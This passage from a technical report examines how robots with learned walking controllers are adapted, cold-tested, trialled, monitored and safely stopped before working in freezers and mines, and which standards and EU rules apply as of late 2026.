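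Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, reduce the danger by limiting how much the policy can change. They freeze each layer's weights $W_0$ and learn a small correction:

$$h=W_0x+BAx$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, and $h$ is its output before the next step of the network. In the preferred version, $A$ is a single row of numbers and $B$ is a single column. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the robot has to learn 512 numbers instead of 65,536. When the body tilts too far, a separate recovery policy takes over and returns the robot to a stable stance.

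| Training method | Average failures while learning to trot | Average failures while learning to jump |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no recovery policy | 14.25 | 69 |
| All weights, with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Small correction, with recovery policy | 0 | 2 |

The failures include falls and collisions, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they happened in simulation or on the real robot. Its text also gives a figure of 27 where the table has 17.5. On a real Go2, an hour of practice improved the jumping reward from −19 to −7, while the reward levelled off near −15 when all the weights were retrained. The researchers tracked the robot on flat ground with motion-capture cameras, which a freezer aisle wouldn't have. They cite earlier methods that needed about 20 minutes for a more restricted robot and 115 minutes per task.

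Based on these results, the company should allow 15 minutes to an hour of practice per condition, in a closed area with the robot on a safety line. It should then stop the learning before people return to the aisle, because a policy that keeps changing during normal work is no longer the one the company tested.

### When conditions drift

Cold changes a joint slowly. The Go2 thigh motor in the earlier example settles at 12 °C in the freezer while it produces 10 W of heat. If the robot then stands idle and the motor produces no heat, the motor cools to about −21 °C in an hour and, with ordinary grease, its friction rises from 1.5 to 5.3 times the value at 24 °C.

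An adaptation module can follow this easily if its training included friction that high. The temperature hardly changes over half a second, and each new estimate replaces the last. Kumar and colleagues also changed the simulated conditions about every 2.5 seconds on average, much faster than a joint cools. But the module can't estimate friction from an idle robot because it has no movement to measure, so the robot needs a thermometer or a gentle warm-up before it sets off.

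Drift is a bigger problem for learning at the site. During half an hour of practice after a cold start, the same joint's friction falls by almost two thirds. A prediction network without a temperature input would learn from a mixture of data from the joint when stiff and when looser, and the resulting policy might not suit the first minutes of a shift or the end of it. The company could add joint temperature as an input and collect the data over several cold starts. Learning at the site is simpler for conditions that stay much the same during practice, such as the mud on one mine ramp.

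Wear develops even more slowly, and a thermometer can't detect it. Sagar and Senanayake cite a two-armed robot whose success rate dropped sharply within weeks, a decline its developers attributed to wear in a few joints. To separate wear from cold, the company could repeat a 20-second hanging test every month, with the joints at the same temperature each time. If the fitted friction has changed, the company should update the simulator and retrain the policy.

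## How is a robot tested before it works in a freezer or a mine?

Developers test a robot in stages that become more realistic and more expensive. They start with simulated conditions left out of training, then use a different simulator, a cold chamber, supervised trials at the site and a gradual release. The cheaper stages catch many faults before anyone risks the robot falling, but only the site has everything that the simulator left out. A robot that performs perfectly in a short trial can still have a high failure rate, so it also needs monitoring and a safe way to stop.

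### Tests in simulation

The company should test the policy on conditions left out of its training. It could reserve one of its mine scans, several frost maps, and certain combinations of slope, joint temperature and battery charge. Repeatedly adjusting the policy until it passes is in effect training on the test, so developers should leave one set of conditions unused until the policy is final.

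Passing a test in simulation shows only that the policy can handle new examples of the physics the simulator includes. If the simulated joints never stiffen, a policy that can't move a stiff leg will still pass.

Testing a policy in a second simulator can expose its reliance on quirks of the first. According to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, Agility Robotics trains its humanoid Digit in NVIDIA's simulator and then runs the same policy in MuJoCo, which calculates contact forces differently. The page is promotional and doesn't report how many faults this found. Two simulators can also leave out the same thing. Both simulators used by Hu and colleagues omitted the static friction of the robot's seals.

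### Surviving the cold and working in it

In a cold-soak test, engineers leave equipment in a chamber until all of it reaches the test temperature. The current edition of the usual standard, IEC 60068-2-1 (IEC, 2025), covers whether equipment can be used, transported or stored at low temperature. But a robot could pass a storage test without moving a joint in the cold, as long as it starts normally after it warms up.

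The 2007 IEC edition describes two tests for equipment that gives off heat. iTeh's *EN 60068-2-1* (2007) explains that in test Ad, engineers switch the equipment on after it has cooled. In test Ae, the equipment stays on throughout. Intertek's *IEC 60068 2 1 Test A* describes test Ae as a way to assess how equipment operates in the cold. Test Ad resembles a cold start after the company's robot has spent a night in the aisle, and test Ae resembles the robot entering the freezer already running. Neither test covers trips to the warm dock, because a separate standard, IEC 60068-2-14, deals with changes of temperature.

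A robot can pass a cold test after a short soak only because its parts are still warmer than the air in the chamber. The Go2 thigh motor in the earlier examples has a thermal time constant of 26 minutes. If the company moved it from a 20 °C room into a chamber at −25 °C, the motor would still be at about −4 °C after 20 minutes and would take about 100 minutes to come within a degree of the air. An insulated battery takes longer, so an overnight soak is safer.

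Testing single joints first is cheaper and makes a fault easier to trace. The closest published example found, *Thermal Characterization of a 6-Positioner, 6.2-mm-Pitch Module for Stage-5 Telescopes* (2026), describes tests of tiny robots that position parts of a telescope, at five temperatures from −20 to 30 °C. The engineers measured how accurately each robot returned to the same position and how much backlash (looseness between gear teeth) it had. A walking robot also needs a test of speed under load, because a test that only turned the joint slowly would miss the loss of torque in quick steps, which was the more dangerous weakness in the knee-joint example.

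The whole robot then goes into the chamber in a harness. The table shows how the company could separate survival from performance.

| Part | It survived the cold | It can do its job in the cold |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | It works normally after warming up | It powers a quick step without cutting out |
| Joint | It turns when the motor starts | It reaches the commanded speed under load |
| Camera | It switches on | It detects an obstacle within the required distance |
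| Whole robot | It stands up | It recovers from a push and completes a round |

The company could push the robot using a test method that ASTM International is developing. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses data from one such test, in which a swinging pendulum hit a Unitree Go2, and analyses how far the robot moved and turned before it was stable again. Repeating the same push at 20 °C and −25 °C would show how much the cold affects the robot's ability to recover its balance.

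### Trials at the site

After the chamber tests, the company needs supervised trials in a closed aisle of the freezer, with the robot on a safety line, because a test chamber doesn't have the freezer's patches of ice, busy doorway or radio dead spots. The trials should include the most difficult times, such as the first minutes after a night in the cold and the day before staff defrost the freezer.

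The trials also need to last as long as a real shift, because failures caused by heat can take a while to appear. Robots overheated after about 5 minutes in tests by Wan and colleagues, 19 minutes in tests by Ségas and colleagues, and 34 minutes in tests by Matsuzawa and colleagues. A ten-minute trial would have missed the last two, even if the team had repeated it many times. Weakness from cold is greatest at the start, so a good trial runs from a cold start to the end of the shift.

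A search found no public reports of robots with learned controllers failing at work in freezers or mines. This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because few of these robots work there and their operators have little reason to publish. The best records come from field research, such as the year of tests in a Quebec forest.

*An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes how a team tested robots in mines, caves and lava tubes. The robots hit concrete and quarry stones and tumbled down stairs. The team toughened them until they could still sense their surroundings and navigate after hard falls. It also moved from prototypes to robots that a field engineer could start by loading a battery and pressing a button, without checking connections or rebooting anything. The company should therefore count every restart or reconnected cable in its trials as a failure, since no developer will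 be there to help during normal work.

### Releasing the robots gradually

After the trials, the company can put one robot to work in an aisle without people, then extend its hours and area before adding more robots. If it released ten robots with the same policy at once, they would all share any hidden fault, and there would be ten chances a day for someone to be hurt instead of one.

*Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) recommends tracking results across a fleet by hardware, calibration and software version. If failures rise after a policy update, the operator can isolate the affected robots and check that they work properly before returning them to service. A company with robots in freezers and mines should also record the site, joint temperature and time since startup. Otherwise, a fault that occurs only in cold starts will look like a small, random rise in failures.

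A new policy also needs new trials. Retraining to fix a problem in the mine can change how the robot walks on ice, so the old freezer results don't cover the new version.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a robot fails independently in each trial with probability $p$. The chance that it succeeds in all $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still gives a flawless run at least a 5% chance is

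$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If the robot fails once, the company needs 473 trials in total to show a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that tests of robots handling objects often have only 10 to 60 trials, far too few for such a claim.

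A small test is still likely to reveal a high failure rate. The policy in the opening example failed half the time in the freezer, so it would have had only about a 3% chance of passing five freezer trials in a row. A morning of testing would probably have exposed the problem.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent the robot's actual work. A separate survey, also titled *Physical AI* (2026), warns that trials may be correlated if they share a setup, an operator or one continuous run. For example, twenty trials on the morning after defrosting all have the same clean floor. Similarly, heise online reports that the Unitree G1 walked 130,000 steps through snow, but one protected robot took them all in one outing.

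Mixing conditions causes a similar problem. If the company runs 300 successful trials but only 20 start with a cold robot, the failure rate in cold starts could still be 13.9%. If the robot has to be left in the cold overnight before each trial, one robot needs 299 nights to show a cold-start failure rate below 1%. Ten robots could do it in a month, but they would have to rotate among different patches of frost to keep the trials reasonably independent.

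Comparing two policies takes even more trials. According to the same survey, a test needs about 356 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate. Scoring progress instead of only success can reduce the number. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, describes a method that cut real trials by about 45% this way. In one case, 18 graded trials established a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials. For a walking robot, the score could include how far each foot slipped and how far the body tilted. The company should still count falls separately, because a good average score can hide a few bad falls.

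When testers can run only a few trials, they can also choose each one based on the results so far. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies this approach for camera angle, table height and object position, with a limit of 100 real trials. It is well suited to finding the worst conditions in a freezer. However, trials chosen because they looked difficult are not a random sample of the robot's work, so the simple formula above doesn't apply to them.

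### Can simulated trials count as evidence?

A graphics card can run thousands of simulated trials in minutes, but adding them to the real trials can give a misleading success rate. Suppose a robot succeeds in 30 of 50 real trials in the cold, and in 95% of 950 simulated trials because the simulator underestimates joint friction. Pooling all 1,000 gives a success rate of 93%, with an apparent margin of error of about 2 percentage points, although the real rate is about 60%. Running more simulated trials would shrink that margin without correcting the estimate.

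Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this error by pairing trials. They recreate each real test in the simulator, compare the results, and use the average difference to adjust a larger set of simulated tests. In its simplest form, their estimate of the real success rate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

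Here $Y_i$ is the result of real trial $i$, $f_i$ is the result of its simulated copy, and the $f_j$ are the results of $N$ additional simulated trials. If the simulated copies of the 50 cold trials succeed 94% of the time, the correction is 60 − 94 = −34 points. Adding this to the 95% success rate in the additional simulated trials gives 61%.

The method helps only if the simulator predicts which real trials will go well. The correction comes from a small number of real trials, so adding simulated trials can't remove its uncertainty. In tests with a robot arm picking up toy kitchen items, Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials when simulation predicted reality moderately well. In another set of tests, the real and simulated results were almost unrelated, and the method didn't reduce the number of real trials needed. A simulator that doesn't model cold joints would probably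 be just as unhelpful for predicting which cold starts fail.

Chen and Weng use simulators in a different way that needs no matched pairs. To decide whether a success rate $\mu$ is plausible, they imagine a gambler betting against it. Before each real trial, a set of simulators suggests a bet $\lambda$, and the gambler's money $M$ then changes according to the real result $y$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

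$$M_{\text{new}}=M_{\text{old}}\,[1+\lambda(y-\mu)]$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 80% and the simulators suggest a lower rate, so the gambler sets $\lambda$ to −1. Each failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and each success multiplies it by 0.8. If the true rate is 80%, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money is at most 5%. After nine failures in 18 trials, the gambler would have about 27 times the starting money, so the tester can reject 80%. The confidence interval consists of the rates that such bets do not reject.

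An inaccurate simulator makes the bets worse, which widens the interval but doesn't make it misleading. The tester can also check the result after every trial and stop at any time. Chen and Weng's intervals were about 32% narrower than those from existing methods in tests with up to 30 trials, but only about 10% narrower in tests with up to 10. Both methods can shorten a freezer trial, but they are far from replacing it.

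### Monitoring the robot at work

Conditions can move outside the range used in training even after a successful trial, for example if a heater fails, someone leaves a door open, or water rises in the mine. The simplest monitor compares the robot's joint temperature, voltage sag, motor current and slips per minute with the limits used in training. A monitor should also check combinations, since a cold battery and an icy ramp may each be within limits while the two together are not.

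Another approach compares what the robot does with what it should do. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* gives the example of a gripper that responds differently after it warms up. The operator can detect this from the motor's current, temperature, load and measured motion, then reduce the gripper's workload and inspect it. If a leg motor drew more current over time for the same movement, that would suggest stiff grease or a worn bearing.

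False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If it checks the robot 50 times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 100,000, it will interrupt the robot about every 33 minutes. Requiring several abnormal readings in a row reduces the interruptions but delays the response to a real slip. A monitor can therefore wait for several readings when it tracks slow changes such as cooling, but it has to respond quickly to slips and falls.

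A robot's response should fit the problem. Slowing down helps with a weak battery and resting helps with a hot motor, but a robot with a blocked camera near a shaft should stop and call a person. A robot that waits for help in a freezer may need to warm up again before it can walk safely. If the Go2 thigh motor is at 12 °C when the robot stops, it cools to about 0 °C in ten minutes, and with ordinary grease its friction rises by nearly half.

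### Why a sudden stop can be dangerous

Cutting the power makes most industrial machines safe, but it may make a walking robot fall over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. A humanoid's safe state is standing still, which it can do only while its motors, sensors and balancing policy keep working.

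Siemens researchers built a 3 by 1.5 m work cell around a Unitree G1 robot. When somebody crosses a light beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a wireless command that brings the robot to a balanced halt. Engineers can rate the beam and the controller using existing standards. A Siemens reference design that cuts power with electrical switches has about 7 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in roughly 15,000 years. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the G1, because its balancing policy and onboard computer have no safety rating.

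The robot also takes time to stop. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step, and braking too hard can tip it over. Ding and colleagues measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the stop itself and estimated a worst case of about 1.1 seconds including detection and communication. With the wireless delay at its configured limit, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. At the walking speed used in safety standards, 1.6 m/s, a person could cover 1.8 to 2 m in those 1.1 to 1.3 seconds, which is more than the cell's shorter side. Low friction would lengthen the stop.

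When the researchers interrupted the wireless link in four ways, the robot stopped without falling in all 12 trials. By the formula above, the failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to predict whether a G1 humanoid robot could stop safely from its current position and movement. They took states recorded during a task, simulated an emergency stop from each, and labelled the state safe if the robot reached a stable stance without falling or colliding. The robot can then stop before it reaches a state where it can't stop safely.

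In five new runs of the real robot, the monitor flagged 94% of the unsafe states but also 30% of the safe ones. The safe and unsafe labels apparently came from simulated stops, so the result doesn't show that the real robot would have stopped safely. Most of the unsafe states in this task involved the upper body hitting something during the stop, not the robot losing its balance while walking.

The monitor was also trained on a limited range of floor friction. When Sun and colleagues raised the simulated friction above that range, it recognized only 75% of unsafe states, down from 89%. They explain that a foot on a very grippy floor can't slide slightly to absorb a hard stop, so the robot tips over. Lowering the friction below the range reduced the figure only to 86.5%, but the lowest value they tested was 0.4, well above the 0.1 typical of wet ice. The company would need to train such a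 monitor on its own floors.

In simulation, Sun and colleagues' monitor recognized over 99% of unsafe states at its most cautious setting, but it also rejected 38% of safe ones. They argue that this detection rate meets the requirements of SIL 2, a recognized safety grade. Ding and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, seem right to be more cautious. They conclude that a monitor trained on data can reduce the risk but doesn't by itself provide the failure rates that certification requires.

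A four-legged robot can also stop by lowering its body to the floor and then switching off. It still needs power to get down safely, and on a slippery ramp it may slide even when lying flat. The company should test stops from every gait, on ice and on slopes, while the robot is cold.

### What the rules require as of December 2026

No published ISO standard covers the safety of walking industrial robots. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, notes that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable without active balancing. ISO revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025 (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). But Ding and colleagues say it still assumes that a robot becomes safe when it stops or loses power. According to a proposal to ISO for a new standard, ISO 10218 also doesn't address the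 risks of moving around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots, and had reached the committee-draft stage by mid-2026. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication would come around mid-2028. Even then, the standard won't solve the company's problem, because ISO's published draft scope excludes the hazards of freezers, underground use and potentially explosive surroundings. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists the same exclusions for the planned European version.

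From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires manufacturers to assess the risks of a machine's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, whether or not a detailed standard exists. It also requires an outside assessment of certain machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and change their own behaviour, which could affect a robot that keeps learning at the site. ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026), a page from Serbia's standards institute, links the draft standard for walking robots to this regulation. If the EU recognizes the finished standard, manufacturers can follow it to show that they meet the requirements it covers, but a freezer robot will still need separate evidence of how it performs in the cold.

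The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring that training match the workplace. Under Article 10(4), data for a high-risk AI system must take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. For a freezer robot, both simulated and recorded data would plausibly have to account for cold joints and frosted floors.

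As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that needs an outside assessment. A policy that keeps a robot upright during an emergency stop could well be such a component. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The company should check how the amended Act treats machinery before relying on the 2024 wording.

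A draft plan from China's industry ministry proposes at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including requirements for how well they adapt to industrial environments, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On December 2, 2026, the ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that these cover humanoids' ethical design, electrical safety and mechanical safety, among other subjects, and that comments are open from December 3 to 9. The mandatory standards still have to be written, and judging by their titles, they probably won't apply to four-legged robots.

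For now, the company has to build its own safety case from the chamber tests, site trials and stopping tests. If a mine has explosive gas or dust, the robot's electrical equipment must also be certified for use there.
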